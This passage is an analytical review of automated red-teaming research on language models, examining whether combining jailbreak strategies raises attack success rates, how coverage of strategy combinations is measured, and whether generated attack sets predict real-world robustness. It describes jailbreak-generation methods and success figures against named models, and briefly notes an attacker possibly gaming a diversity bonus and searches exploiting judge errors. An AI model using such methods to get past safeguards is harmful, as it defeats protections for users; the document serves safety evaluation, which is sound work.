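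Two effects could also have cancelled each other out. A prompt with three strategies might be more persuasive but less likely to preserve the seed request. Suppose 80% of the one-strategy prompts for Mistral-7B preserved the request, and 70% of the three-strategy prompts did. If only those prompts could succeed, their success rates would be 31.5% and 35.8%, so combining strategies would help when the request was preserved. The 80% and 70% are invented, but a similar difference is possible. The system discarded prompts that a classifier labelled off topic and started again with a new draw, but it did not use WildTeaming's filter for prompts that had lost their harmful content.

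The judge, Meta's safety classifier Llama Guard 2, did not have the seed request as input and may have made more mistakes on one kind of prompt than on the other. To produce these results, such errors would have to offset a real benefit almost exactly on two targets. That is possible, but a simpler explanation is that combining strategies has little or no effect.

The result also conflicts less with the H4RM3L trend than it seems to. Zymet and colleagues measured the effect of giving a teacher additional tactics at random, whereas the H4RM3L search kept the additions that accompanied success. Both results would follow if a few combinations worked well and most extra strategies did nothing.

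### New attempts or stronger prompts

Huang's study of text transformations shows that combining them can produce very high success rates without making any of them stronger. He applied each of his 20 transformations separately to the 320 requests in HarmBench's test set, and many did poorly. But different transformations broke different requests, so when he counted a request as broken if at least one of the 20 had worked, the success rate was much higher than for any single transformation. This was true of every model he tested.

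He then drew random chains of transformations, with 25 chains for each request. A request counted as broken if any of them worked:

| Target | ASR per seed request, 25 attempts |
|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 91.2% |
| GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini (each) | 88.1% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 87.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 83.8% |

Success rates were low with only one random chain per request. Huang found that 25 chains produced results comparable to those of the 20 single transformations together. He infers that a random chain may be about as effective, on average, as a single transformation.

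The table sets a lower limit on how effective the chains were. If $A$ is the per-seed ASR after $K$ independently drawn attempts, the average success rate per attempt $\bar p$ must satisfy

$$\bar p\ \ge\ 1-(1-A)^{1/K}.$$

The two sides are equal when all requests are equally hard. If some are harder than others, the average has to be higher to reach the same total. The lower limit is 7.0% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 9.3% for Claude 3 Opus, so an attack that fails more than nine times in ten could have produced these headline rates.

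The chains also had five more attempts than the single transformations. If each attempt succeeded independently 8% of the time, 20 attempts would succeed on 81% of requests and 25 would succeed on 88%, so an advantage of six or seven points for the chains would not show that they were better. More attempts also give the judge more chances to mark a failure as a success, so the true rates may be lower than those in the table.

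Combining still gives testers more to try once they have run out of single transformations. Huang set the targets' randomness to zero, so sending the same prompt twice should give the same answer, and 20 transformations used singly allow only 20 different attempts. They form 380 ordered pairs and 6,840 ordered triples, including chains that make no sense.

That advantage is smaller for a teacher that writes prose. It can write 25 different period letters containing the same question about the novel's ending, or 25 different scenes at the reading club. A researcher should compare 25 combined prompts with 25 single-strategy prompts that the teacher has written afresh each time, to find out whether combinations add anything beyond new wording. The result would depend on how often later letters succeed after the first ones fail. If a request that fails in one letter nearly always fails in the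 others, a new combination may be more useful than another letter, even when its own success rate is lower.

A provider may also tighten its safeguards after seeing many harmful exchanges from one account, as Anthropic's reaction to the H4RM3L experiments shows. A stronger prompt then has an advantage over many weak ones, and a per-seed ASR with 25 attempts doesn't reflect that advantage.

### What CoP's success rates and frequencies leave out

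Xiong and colleagues report some of the highest success rates for a system built around combining strategies. CoP's teacher chooses from seven principles and revises its prompt over several rounds, usually up to ten. The ASRs are per seed request, over 400 HarmBench requests unless the table gives another number:

| Target | Released | CoP's ASR |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B Chat | July 2023 | 77.0% |
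| Llama 2 13B Chat | July 2023 | 76.8% |
| Llama 2 70B Chat | July 2023 | 72.5% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | November 2023 | 88.8% |
| Gemma 7B | February 2024 | 71.0% |
| Gemini Pro 1.5 | February 2024 | 78.0% |
| Llama 3 8B | April 2024 | 71.0% |
| Llama 3 70B | April 2024 | 72.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (50 requests) | 2024 | 38.0% |
| OpenAI o1 (50 requests) | 2024 | 60.0% |

CoP beat the other automated methods on all of these models, often by a wide margin. On GPT-4 Turbo, though, it led AutoDAN-Turbo, which learns a library of strategies in advance, by only a quarter of a percentage point, or one request. None of the other methods is a version of CoP limited to one principle, and two of them, PAIR and TAP, also write prompts that contain several strategies. The results therefore compare complete systems, which differ in teacher, feedback and number of queries.

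Some of those other parts have a large effect. On a subset of requests for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, CoP's ASR rose from 13.6% to 36.4% when Xiong and colleagues replaced the judge that guides its search and relaxed the score at which the search stops. Because changing the feedback raised ASR this much with the same principles, it is hard to say how much of CoP's success comes from combining principles.

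The query counts raise another doubt about how much the chosen principles contribute to CoP's ASR. The published algorithm sends a first rewrite to the target before the teacher has chosen any principles. Successful attacks took an average of 1.357 queries on Gemini Pro 1.5 and 1.512 on GPT-4 Turbo. If those counts include the first query, at least 64% of the successes on Gemini and 49% of those on GPT-4 Turbo came from that first rewrite, because every other success needed two or more queries.

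Xiong and colleagues also counted the principles behind successful prompts for six of the models. "Expand" alone accounted for 12% of the successes, or 78 prompts. The most common pairing, "expand" with "phrase insertion", accounted for 9.8%, or 64 prompts, and "expand" with "style change" for 6.0%. These are shares of all successes and don't show how often each strategy succeeded when it was tried, so they don't by themselves establish the paper's claim that expansion is the most effective strategy.

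The ranking could reverse depending on how many times the teacher tried each strategy. If it tried "expand" alone 1,000 times and the pairing 200 times, their success rates would be 7.8% and 32%, so the pairing would be about four times as effective. If it tried "expand" alone 200 times and the pairing 1,000 times, the rates would be 39% and 6.4%. The published frequencies would be the same in both cases. They depend on both how well a strategy works and how often the teacher uses it, so they don't establish whether single principles or combinations succeed more often.

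The same problem affects the paper's conclusion about "shorten". Xiong and colleagues infer that safety training works better against condensed requests than diluted ones because "shorten" is not among the common successful choices. But the teacher may have chosen it less often. The paper also attributes 31.6% of successes against Claude 3.5 Sonnet to expansion, which is probably only six of 19 prompts, since 38% of the 50 requests succeeded.

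### Evidence from models of 2025 and 2026

Almost all of these experiments used models from 2023 and 2024. There appears to be no published test on newer models that varies only the number of strategies. The closest work shows more about which strategies to combine than about how many.

*A Multimodal Automatic Redteaming Evaluation based on Atomic Jailbreak Strategy Decoupling* (2026) combines text and image strategies against GPT-5. A planner component selects six strategies for each attack. The paper reports how often the planner chose each strategy and also how often the resulting combinations succeeded, which CoP's frequencies don't show. A few text strategies were both chosen often and successful, while some image strategies never succeeded.

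However, these rates measure whole combinations, so a strategy's score depends on the other five strategies used with it. The planner also chose the unsuccessful strategies very rarely. If it used a strategy only three times, and combinations containing that strategy worked 40% of the time, there would be a 22% chance of seeing no successes. Every attack combines six strategies, so the experiment can't show whether six work better than one.

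Timm and colleagues' July 2026 tests offer better data, because the team built 1,000 combinations at random and ran all of them against each model. Each combination has one core strategy that carries the request, a random selection of supporting techniques, at most one transformation such as an encoding, and sometimes a follow-up message. The team allowed only one transformation because chaining several tended to produce prompts that the models couldn't parse.

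Because the techniques were combined at random, the effect of each one is easy to estimate. For each technique, Timm and colleagues subtracted the success rate of combinations without it from the rate of combinations with it. The five techniques that their expert favoured most relative to random selection all raised the success rate. Five that the expert left out had almost no effect or lowered it. Some techniques helped across several models and fields, while others helped in one and hurt in another. Adding a strategy therefore does not reliably strengthen a prompt, even on the two newer models that were easiest to break.

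The choice of strategies made a much larger difference. For Grok 4.5, 77% of the expert's combinations were universal jailbreaks, compared with 6.3% of the random ones. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the figures were 46% and 1.8%. Both sets consist of combinations, so the gap reflects which techniques were chosen, not the fact that they were combined. Timm and colleagues advise developers that jailbreaks often become more effective when several techniques are combined. Their results show this for well-chosen techniques, but also show that adding a poorly chosen one can make an attack less effective.

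The same runs could show whether success depends on the number of supporting techniques, since that number varies across the random combinations and each combination was tested on 40 requests in the first stage. The analysis would have to account for which techniques were present. It would still need baseline prompts that use only the core strategy, and a check that long combinations aren't failing because the target can't follow them.

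The comparison would be harder on the most resistant models. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) measured success per attempt and counted an answer as harmful only if at least four of five judges agreed. Persuasion prompts, with one try and no feedback, succeeded 0.42% of the time against Claude Fable 5, 3.00% against Claude Opus 4.8 and 7.63% against Claude Fable 5.1. On Fable 5.1, a full search that refined its prompts did less than one percentage point better than simple persuasion, but the gap between the methods was much wider on the other two models.

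Detecting differences between such low rates requires very large experiments. If combining strategies doubled the success rate from 3% to 6%, a study would need about 750 independent attempts with each kind of prompt to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. To detect a doubling from 0.42% to 0.84%, it would need about 5,600 for each. A study could increase its number of attempts by making many per request, but attempts at the same request would not be independent, so it would need more of them to be equally certain.

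## How much of the space of combinations a generator reaches

Tests by Timm and colleagues in July 2026 showed that some combinations of techniques defeat safeguards far more often than others. A test set that leaves out the strong combinations will make a model look safer than it is, so a low attack success rate is weak evidence of safety unless readers know which combinations the teacher produced. Researchers have measured this coverage in at least four ways, which often give conflicting figures.

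### Four measures of breadth

In a grid with kinds of harmful request as rows and strategies as columns, each prompt goes in one cell, and coverage is the share of cells with at least one prompt. If a publisher wants to protect five secrets about a novel and has six strategies to test, the grid has 30 cells, and prompts in 24 of them give 80% coverage. A prompt that combines two strategies doesn't fit this grid because it belongs in two columns.

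To measure combinations directly, researchers can count pairs or triples of strategies. An inventory of $n$ strategies contains

$$\binom{n}{2}=\frac{n(n-1)}{2}\ \text{pairs}\qquad\text{and}\qquad\binom{n}{3}=\frac{n(n-1)(n-2)}{6}\ \text{triples}.$$

Pair coverage is the share of these pairs that occur together in at least one prompt.

Measuring spread in embedding space requires no list of strategies. A program turns each prompt into an embedding, computes the similarity of every pair, and averages the results. Identical texts have a similarity of 1, and a lower average means a wider spread.

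For each seed request, the number of distinct successes is how many clearly different prompts made the target comply within a fixed number of attempts.

Suppose one teacher writes twenty nineteenth-century letters between members of a reading club, all asking how the novel ends, each with new characters, a new town and new gossip. The average similarity between the letters may be fairly low, but they all use the same pair of strategies. Another teacher writes one page that contains five strategies and reuses it with a different request each time. Its prompts are almost identical but cover ten pairs of strategies.

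The number of distinct successes depends on the target as well as the teacher. If the publisher improves the assistant until it refuses everything, that number falls to zero, even though the prompts are as varied as before.

### Trillions of instructions, nine families of tactics

The 5,688 tactic clusters in *WILDTEAMING at Scale* make about 16.2 million pairs and 30.7 billion triples, before anyone has chosen a request. Zymet and colleagues use 50,500 requests and 13,311 tactics from the same project. They put the number of possible instructions with one request and two tactics at over 8 trillion:

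$$50{,}500\times 13{,}311^2\approx 8.9\times10^{12}.$$

Each of their main experiments had 10,000 trials, which would sample roughly one in 900 million of these instructions. The formula counts each pair of tactics twice, once in each order. If order doesn't matter, the sample is about one in 450 million for two tactics and about one in 2 trillion for three.

These figures greatly overstate the variety available because many entries are near-duplicates. "Ask the assistant to play a librarian" and "ask the assistant to play an archivist" might count as two tactics, and each would form its own pairs with every other tactic. Doubling a list by rewording each entry roughly quadruples the number of pairs without adding any new ideas.

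Zymet and colleagues' clustering of their successful attacks illustrates the difference. On Llama 3 70B, it produced nine families of tactics and 14 clusters of requests. There are only 504 ways to choose one cluster of requests and two different families.

The useful count of combinations lies between 504 and several trillion. The lower figure is too small because clusters built from successes leave out whatever failed, and because a family as broad as "fictitious framing" can contain prompts that a target model responds to very differently. A total in the trillions mainly reflects how many descriptions the researchers collected.

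### Covering every pair

Software testers have a similar problem, since a program with many settings has too many combinations to test them all. *Practical Combinatorial Testing* (Kuhn, Kacker and Lei, 2010), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, describes a common solution called pairwise testing. Testers choose a set of tests so that, for any two settings, every combination of their values appears in at least one test.

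Pairwise testing works because few faults need many conditions at once. A fault that needs two conditions might make a program fail only when the pressure is below 10 and the volume is above 300. In a NASA application, a single value was enough to trigger 67% of the failures. Combinations of up to two values accounted for 93%, and combinations of up to three for 98%. Across the systems discussed, no failure needed more than six values. Pairwise testing may still miss 10% to 40% of faults, or more.

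To apply this to revision strategies, suppose the publisher has seven, labelled A to G, and wants three in each prompt. There are 21 pairs, and each prompt contains three of them, so at least seven prompts are necessary. These seven are enough:

$$ABC,\quad ADE,\quad AFG,\quad BDF,\quad BEG,\quad CDG,\quad CEF.$$

Every pair occurs exactly once, whereas seven sets of three drawn at random would cover about 14 pairs on average. However, each prompt contains just one triple, so the design covers seven of the 35 possible triples, or 20%.

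The calculation assumes that the teacher applies every assigned strategy. If each strategy is present 90% of the time, independently of the others, a given pair survives with probability $0.9^2=0.81$, and the expected number of covered pairs is

$$21\times0.81\approx17.$$

About five of the seven triples would keep all three strategies. Each pair has only one prompt, so if a strategy is missing from that prompt, no other prompt covers the lost pairs. Having the teacher write a second version of all seven prompts would raise the expected number of covered pairs to about 20.

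Coverage figures also depend on whether the absence of a strategy counts as something to test. Kuhn, Dominguez Mendoza and colleagues illustrate this in *Combinatorial Coverage Measurement Concepts and Applications* with four tests of a program with four on-off settings. Any two settings have four possible states: both on, both off, or either one on alone. The tests include all four states for only two of the six pairs of settings, which is 33% coverage by one measure, but they include 19 of the 24 states across all pairs, which is 79% by another.

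The seven prompts above include all four states of every pair of strategies, so their pair coverage is 100% by either measure. Each of the 35 triples has eight possible states, 280 in all, and the seven prompts include 224 of them. Their triple coverage is 80% if every state counts, but 20% if all three strategies must be present. A red-teaming report should give the 20% figure for claims about combined prompts. The states that lack one or more of the strategies are still useful, because they provide the comparisons needed to tell whether a combination adds anything.

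Pairwise testing works less well for language models than for ordinary software. The program in the pressure example fails every time its two conditions hold, whereas a model may refuse a prompt nine times and comply on the tenth. If a pair of strategies succeeds on 10% of independent attempts, it takes 22 attempts for a 90% chance of at least one success. The seven prompts would then become 154 for each seed request. Each pair also appears with only one other strategy. If that third strategy weakens the prompt, the pair will look ineffective even though it might have succeeded without it. There are apparently no figures like NASA's for jailbreaks, so nobody knows what share of successful prompts depends on two strategies, or on five.

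Even so, counting pairs can make large experiments easier to interpret. Timm and colleagues tested 1,000 random combinations of their 67 building blocks, about 0.001% of the more than 100 million possible, but those blocks form only 2,211 pairs. If each combination had contained five blocks and all pairs had been equally likely, the 1,000 combinations would have covered about 99% of the pairs. The real figure will differ because the team's rules for building combinations excluded some pairs. By the same calculation, 1,000 prompts that each combined five of WildTeaming's 5,688 clusters would cover about 0.06% of the pairs. Almost all of that difference comes from WildTeaming's finer division of strategies.

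### Distinct successes for one request

The harder measure from *WILDTEAMING at Scale*, which looks for up to five different successful attacks on one request in 30 attempts, has an exact form. Let $\text{ASR}_{30}^{@i}$ be the share of requests for which it finds at least $i$ different successful prompts. The score averages this share for one to five successes:

$$\text{ASR}_{30}^{\times5}=\frac{1}{5}\sum_{i=1}^{5}\text{ASR}_{30}^{@i}.$$

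This is the average number of distinct successes per request, counting at most five, divided by five. A method that finds only one distinct successful prompt for each request scores 20%.

The researchers compared WildTeaming with PAIR and with AutoDAN, which starts from jailbreaks written by people and evolves them. These are the results for 159 HarmBench requests, with Vicuna-7B as the target:

| | WildTeaming | PAIR | AutoDAN |
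|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ASR per seed request | 93.1% | 94.3% | 89.3% |
| Distinct-success score | 88.1% | 59.5% | 19.4% |
| Distinct successes per request, up to five | 4.4 | 3.0 | 1.0 |
| Similarity among the first five successes | 0.722 | 0.790 | 0.972 |
| Similarity among all successes | 0.527 | 0.530 | 0.969 |
| Tactic clusters found | 55 | 27 | 36 |

WildTeaming and PAIR had about the same ordinary ASR, but WildTeaming found about three distinct successes for every two of PAIR's. It drew new tactics for every attempt, whereas PAIR's revisions tended to resemble one another. WildTeaming's advantage was smaller on GPT-4, where it scored 60.1% to PAIR's 44.9%, or about 3.0 distinct successes to 2.2.

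The measures agree little in the other rows. WildTeaming's successful prompts contained twice as many tactic clusters as PAIR's, but the average similarity among all successful prompts was nearly the same for both methods. That average is taken mostly over pairs of prompts for different requests, and a prompt about hacking will differ from one about weapons however they are written. AutoDAN's prompts were almost copies of one another but contained more tactic clusters than PAIR's.

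The distinct-success score also depends on the similarity threshold. The researchers counted two prompts as different if their embedding similarity was below 0.75. WildTeaming's average of 0.722 is just under this threshold and PAIR's 0.790 is just over it, so a modest difference in similarity becomes a large difference in distinct successes. Many more of PAIR's prompts would probably count as different at a threshold of 0.80, while both methods would lose some distinct successes at 0.70. Reporting the score at several thresholds would show how much of WildTeaming's lead depends on this choice.

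A similarity below 0.75 doesn't guarantee different strategies either. Two period letters with different characters and towns could pass as distinct. The distinct-success score can also rise when prompts have more in common. By default, WildTeaming always includes the tactic of supplying the answer's opening sentence. When the researchers stopped requiring it in a smaller test on Vicuna-7B, the score fell from 86.8% to 80.5%. Requiring the tactic made prompts more likely to succeed, which produced more distinct successes even though every prompt shared a strategy.

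### Replacing 500 clusters with 20 features

If most entries in a large inventory are near-duplicates, a much smaller inventory should work about as well. Bravansky, Kubon and colleagues (2025), in *Dataset Featurization*, tested this with WildTeaming's tactics. They took 1,000 prompts from WildJailbreak and had GPT-4o propose features, short descriptions that are true or false of a given prompt. They merged similar features and dropped any that applied to fewer than 5% of the prompts. Then they built a list by repeatedly adding the feature that most helped a language model predict the text of the prompts.

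For the comparison, the open model Mistral 7B wrote prompts using either four of the 20 best features or four tactics from WildTeaming's 500 main clusters. There are 4,845 ways to choose four features from 20 and about 2.6 billion ways to choose four clusters from 500. The distinct-success scores were nevertheless similar on two of the three targets:

| Target | 20 features | 500 clusters |
|---|---|---|
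| GPT-4o | 49.4% | 45.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 20.9% | 18.2% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 60.6% | 71.2% |

Bravansky and colleagues suggest that the 5% cut-off explains the loss on Gemini, where unusual attacks worked well. If so, common strategies are enough to find most weaknesses in some models, but other models have weaknesses that only rare strategies reveal. A tester can't know in advance which kind of model they are testing.

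Embedding similarity gives a different ranking. On Gemini, the 20 features produced fewer distinct successes but slightly more varied ones, with an average similarity of 0.532 against 0.542. On GPT-4o, they produced more distinct successes but slightly less varied ones, with an average of 0.530 against 0.522. These differences in similarity are small enough to be chance, which is a reason not to rely on this average when comparing generators.

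Another possible explanation for the result is that a small teacher such as Mistral 7B turns many different instructions into much the same prompt. In that case, the 500 clusters would contain variety that never reached the target model, and a better teacher might have gained more from them.

### Selection that learns from successes

Zymet and colleagues built a system that favors the instructions most likely to work out of the many available. In each trial, it draws 500 random instructions, and a small neural network estimates each one's chance of success and how uncertain that estimate is. The system then draws a score for each instruction from the range of plausible values and uses the instruction with the highest score. An instruction can score highest because its estimated chance of success is high or because that estimate is very uncertain. The system then updates the network with the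 judge's verdict and, after a success, never uses that exact instruction again.

One setting controls how much the system explores. Zymet and colleagues call the more exploratory version "subtle" and the version that mostly exploits what it has learned "aggressive". These are the results on Llama 3.3 70B, with 10,000 trials in each row:

| Selection | Tactics per prompt | Successes | Distinct requests among them | Average similarity of those requests |
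|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 1 | 1,830 | 1,763 | 0.164 |
| Random | 3 | 1,771 | 1,709 | 0.159 |
| Subtle | 1 | 2,465 | 2,240 | 0.155 |
| Aggressive | 1 | 5,579 | 1,900 | 0.240 |
| Aggressive | 3 | 3,711 | 2,725 | 0.170 |

With one tactic, aggressive selection produced three times as many successes as random selection but only 8% more distinct requests. On average, each successful request succeeded about three times. The requests were also more alike, so measured by similarity, aggressive selection covered a clearly narrower range than random selection.

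The narrowing affected requests much more than tactics. If the 5,579 successes had come evenly from the whole pool, they would have included about 5,280 distinct requests and 4,560 distinct tactics. They actually included 1,900 requests and 3,435 tactics. Zymet and colleagues infer from a similar pattern on Mistral-7B that safeguards protect against kinds of request more than kinds of tactic. That is plausible, but the tactics may instead have mattered less, either because many are near-duplicates or because the teacher did not follow them closely.

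The system's successful requests gradually became more alike. On Mistral-7B, their average similarity was 0.147 over the first 500 successes and 0.332 at the end of the run. In the subtle version it stayed close to 0.155 throughout. A short aggressive run may therefore look broad even if a longer one would keep returning to the same weaknesses. The longer run may also return to the judge's weaknesses, since a request that the judge often wrongly marks as a success gets the same reward as one that works.

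Going from one tactic to three under aggressive selection cut successes from 5,579 to 3,711 but raised distinct requests from 1,900 to 2,725. The network probably has more to learn when each instruction contains three tactics, so it learns more slowly and uses more trials on a wider range of requests. Combining tactics is a less likely explanation for the extra breadth, because the same change under random selection left the number of distinct requests almost the same. Zymet and colleagues also link the lower success rate to the larger input and describe the number of tactics as a way to control diversity.

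The three-tactic version is still attractive for building a test set because it found more distinct requests than any other version in the table. However, the number of distinct requests is little indication of how many combinations of tactics it covers. Each three-tactic prompt contains three pairs, so 10,000 prompts can contain at most 30,000 of the 88.6 million pairs in the pool, or about 0.03%.

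### Rewarding empty cells

A more direct way to get breadth is to reward the teacher for it. DACE, a system by Yu and colleagues, gives an attacker a bonus for little-used strategies. It applies the bonus to the 120 cells of a grid that crosses 12 categories of harm with ten attack styles, including role play, slang and hypotheticals. The styles come from Rainbow Teaming, an earlier method that alters existing prompts to fill an archive organised by the prompts' characteristics. The attacker declares one cell for each prompt, and it receives half the bonus if the attack fails.

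Over the last 15 steps of training, DACE's prompts covered 106 of the 120 cells (88.33%), almost twice as many as prompts from *MAGIC*'s attacker, which has no grid to fill and covered 55 (45.83%).

Coverage treats a cell with one prompt the same as a cell with a thousand. Entropy takes the balance between cells into account. If a share $p_b$ of the prompts falls in cell $b$, then

$$H=-\sum_b p_b\ln p_b,$$

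and $e^H$ is the number of equally used cells that would give the same entropy. DACE's entropy was 3.457 and *MAGIC*'s was 3.382, which correspond to about 32 and 29 equally used cells. So DACE reached many more cells, but most of its prompts were still concentrated in relatively few of them. The average embedding similarity hardly differed either, at 0.326 for DACE and 0.331 for *MAGIC*.

The archive of successful attacks that DACE accumulated throughout training was much better balanced. It had at least one attack in every cell and an entropy of 4.298, equivalent to about 74 equally used cells. A developer would test a model much more broadly with that archive than with only the latest prompts.

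Since the bonus depends on what the attacker declares, the attacker could declare a rare style but write in another. Yu and colleagues had an independent classifier relabel 4,000 prompts at each of three points in training. It agreed with both the declared harm and the declared style 94% to 96% of the time. The mismatched prompts earned no more bonus than the others, so there is little sign that the attacker was exploiting the bonus.

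When the attacker had the grid but no bonus, its archive covered only 34.7% of the cells at the end of training, compared with 100% with the bonus. Entropy fell to the equivalent of about 12 equally used cells. A teacher with a long list of strategies may likewise keep using only a few of them unless something makes it use the rest.

Full coverage applies only to the grid that the researchers chose. Yu and colleagues removed two of the 14 harm categories in their starting taxonomy. They dropped sexual content because their judge too often labelled harmless prompts as unsafe, and abuse of code interpreters because their models had no such tool. A new style that fits none of the ten columns adds nothing to coverage, and a prompt that combines styles counts only toward its declared style. Ten styles form 45 pairs, so a grid with a column for each pair would need 540 cells. A set of prompts that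 fills all 120 original cells might fill very few of the 540.

### Varying who is asking

Personas add another kind of variety. *Persona-Conditioned Adversarial Prompting (PCAP)* (Morasso, Halimi and colleagues, 2026) gives the teacher an invented identity with an age, a job, a life story and hobbies, and rewrites the request to suit that person. A retired schoolteacher and a young journalist might both want to know how the novel ends, but they would ask in different words and for different reasons. Each persona also gets a few strategies and a separate search for a successful prompt.

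PCAP extends the search method TAP by adding personas. The two were compared on 50 requests, with OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS 120B as the target. With Llama 3.3 70B as the teacher, six personas raised the average number of successful prompts per request from 0.72 to 2.98, while the number of queries rose from 56 to 90. With the smaller Granite 3.3 8B as the teacher, successful prompts rose from 1.05 to 1.98, but queries rose from 37 to 169, so each query produced fewer successes than with TAP. Because PCAP runs six searches where TAP runs one, six TAP searches without personas would be a fairer comparison.

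Adding only the strategies to TAP helped it succeed on more requests but hardly changed the number of successful prompts per request. Adding only the personas produced another 1.42 successful prompts per request for Llama 3.3 70B. Giving each persona two, three or four strategies made little difference. Personas therefore seem to be a good source of varied prompts for the same request, though much of that variety may come from new stories and vocabulary.

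Some evidence suggests that the strategies also became more varied. Morasso and colleagues had GPT-OSS 120B label the strategies in the successful prompts, then measured how far their frequencies were from equal, with 0 meaning that every strategy was equally common. The average was 1.87 for PCAP and 6.38 for TAP, which relied heavily on role play. Role play still accounted for 30% to 50% of PCAP's successes. Because these figures leave out failed prompts, they reflect which strategies worked against the target as well as which ones the teacher tried.

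Prompts that made the same request had an average similarity of 0.62 to 0.67, depending on the teacher. This is below the 0.75 threshold that WildTeaming used to separate different prompts. Morasso and colleagues give no figure for TAP, so it isn't clear how much the personas contributed.

A set of prompts can be well spread out on average and still contain many close copies. A filter that discarded any candidate with a similarity above 0.75 to another candidate removed 35% to 44% of them, depending on the teacher. With the filter, Llama 3.3 70B needed about a third fewer queries and still succeeded on 94.6% of requests, compared with 97.3% without it, but the number of successful prompts per request fell from 2.98 to 2.15.

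## What successful generation shows about a model's tested safety

Suppose a developer has generated thousands of combined prompts and the target has refused nearly all of them. To conclude that this was a broad test of the model's safety, the developer needs three premises:

1. The teacher model writes valid combined prompts.
2. Those prompts resemble what real attackers would try.
3. The target's results on them carry over to prompts that the teacher never wrote.

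A developer can check validity by reading the prompts and discarding refusals, malformed outputs, and rewrites that have lost a strategy or the original request. Even a perfect validity score would measure only the teacher's work. For example, a publisher testing whether an assistant gives away a novel's ending might confirm that 300 letters and reading-club scenes all ask for it. The publisher still wouldn't know how real readers would ask, or whether an assistant that withholds the ending when given the letters would also withhold it when asked for a crossword clue about the last chapter.

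### Whether generated prompts resemble real attacks

A teacher mostly works from a list of previously described strategies, so a new kind of attack can enter the test only if the teacher invents it. Different projects also reuse the same lists. In *Granite Guardian*, which describes a family of IBM models that detect risky prompts and answers, Padhi, Nagireddy and colleagues (2024) generated training prompts using 24 strategies from earlier work, including *WILDTEAMING at Scale*. Zymet and colleagues, Hossain and colleagues, and Bravansky and colleagues also drew on WildTeaming's material. An attack that was missing from WildTeaming's chat logs may therefore be missing from all of these projects, so a model that resists all their prompts hasn't passed a series of independent tests.

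The mix of strategies can also differ from what attackers choose. *AutoPI* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026) reports that the usual prompt-injection benchmarks for AI agents cover only two to four of its six technique classes. Obfuscation, social engineering and faked message structure were far more common in attacks on a live defence than in curated collections.

The teacher also tends to write in a particular style. *WILDTEAMING at Scale* measured perplexity, which is low when a language model finds a text easy to predict. Successful prompts against Vicuna-7B averaged 8.65 for WildTeaming and 13.74 for AutoDAN, which starts from jailbreaks written by people. The researchers count low perplexity as an advantage because natural-looking attacks are harder to defend against, but it may also mean that the prompts read like typical model prose. Few teachers would ask for a story's ending by typing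 "ok but whats the twist tho", as a reader might.

A trained attacker can end up using an even narrower range of strategies. In preliminary runs for *GPT-Red*, OpenAI's attacker often settled on a small class of strategies when it faced only one defending model. Training it against many defenders with different strengths encouraged it to look for each one's weaknesses.

The best reply is that WildTeaming's strategies came from real users whom nobody had hired to attack a chatbot, so the strategies are realistic even if the teacher's wording is not. A list of known strategies can also lead to new attacks. Doumbouya and colleagues found programs that used Morse code, Pig Latin and a simple letter-substitution cipher, none of which appeared in their starting examples. They suspect that other encodings in those examples, such as Base64, led the language model to these. GPT-Red found an attack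 that imitates the target's reasoning, which was new when OpenAI discovered it. Another research group found the same attack at about the same time, so people would also try at least one of the attacks the machine invented.

OpenAI also compared its attacker models with people, using scenarios from a 2025 prompt-injection challenge. GPT-5.5, writing a single attack without access to the target, did about as well as the human participants, and GPT-Red did much better. People may still find scenarios or classes of attack that GPT-Red misses, according to the paper. Even when people and models succeed at similar rates, they may be using different attacks.

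Realistic prompts matter most for estimating how often attacks would succeed in practice. A prompt that no user would write still exposes a weakness if it works. But a 2% success rate on generated letters predicts the success rate among real readers only if readers ask in similar ways. Real attackers also adapt to each refusal, which a fixed set of prompts cannot reproduce.

### Whether results carry over to other prompts

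WildTeaming's training experiment offers a direct test of carry-over. The researchers trained a small Llama 2 model on about 300,000 general examples, with or without 200,000 from WildJailbreak, and attacked the resulting models with two sets of prompts. One set contained 2,000 harmful prompts from the same generator, which they had kept out of training. The other contained "Do Anything Now" templates written by people. They also counted how often each model refused 250 harmless prompts that looked like attacks. The ASRs here are shares of prompts:

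| Safety data in training | ASR, held-out generated prompts | ASR, human-written templates | Harmless look-alikes refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.0% | 66.0% | 0.8% |
| Refusals already in the general data | 60.4% | 49.7% | 1.6% |
| Older public safety data | 67.7% | 27.3% | 0.4% |
| WildJailbreak, harmful prompts only | 0.2% | 36.7% | 54.4% |
| WildJailbreak, harmful and harmless prompts | 1.7% | 14.0% | 1.6% |

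Compared with relying on the refusals already in the general data, training on the full WildJailbreak set cut the attack success rate from 60.4% to 1.7% on the generator's own prompts, but only from 49.7% to 14.0% on human-written templates. The templates went from being the weaker attack to succeeding about eight times as often as the generated prompts. A developer who tested the trained model only with the generator would have greatly underestimated the remaining risk.

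Testing with the generator's prompts also gave the wrong safety ranking of the models. The model trained only on harmful prompts had the lowest attack success rate on the generator's prompts, 0.2%, but human-written templates succeeded against it 36.7% of the time, more than twice as often as against the model trained on the full set.

These results come from one small model in 2024. Training a model on a generator's prompts also makes that generator's held-out prompts unusually easy for the model to resist. A developer who uses a generator only for testing avoids this problem unless they train the model on the failures and then test it with new prompts from the same generator. *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) makes the general point that a broad improvement is hard to distinguish from overfitting to a known set of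 tests when evaluators pay little attention to coverage and novelty.

In *Rainbow Teaming*, Samvelyan, Raparthy and colleagues (2024) attacked a model again after training it to refuse earlier attacks. Their method searches for a successful prompt for each cell of a grid with ten kinds of harm and ten attack styles. They ran it 15 times against Llama 2 7B Chat, trained the model to refuse the prompts from 12 of the runs, and tested it on the 300 prompts from the other three. As judged by GPT-4, the attack success rate on those 300 prompts fell from 92% to 0.3% (one prompt). They then ran a new search against the trained model, and after 2,000 rounds, 39% of the prompts in the new grid succeeded.

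The 0.3% is the success rate of prompts that the search had found against the old model. The 39% is the share of cells in which a new search found a prompt that worked on the trained model, even though that model had seen 12 prompts from every cell. Missing combinations can't explain the difference, because all the runs used the same 100 cells. Doumbouya and colleagues saw a similar pattern in their attack programs, where small variations on one attack could have very different success rates. Refusing one prompt is therefore weak evidence that the model will refuse another from the same cell.

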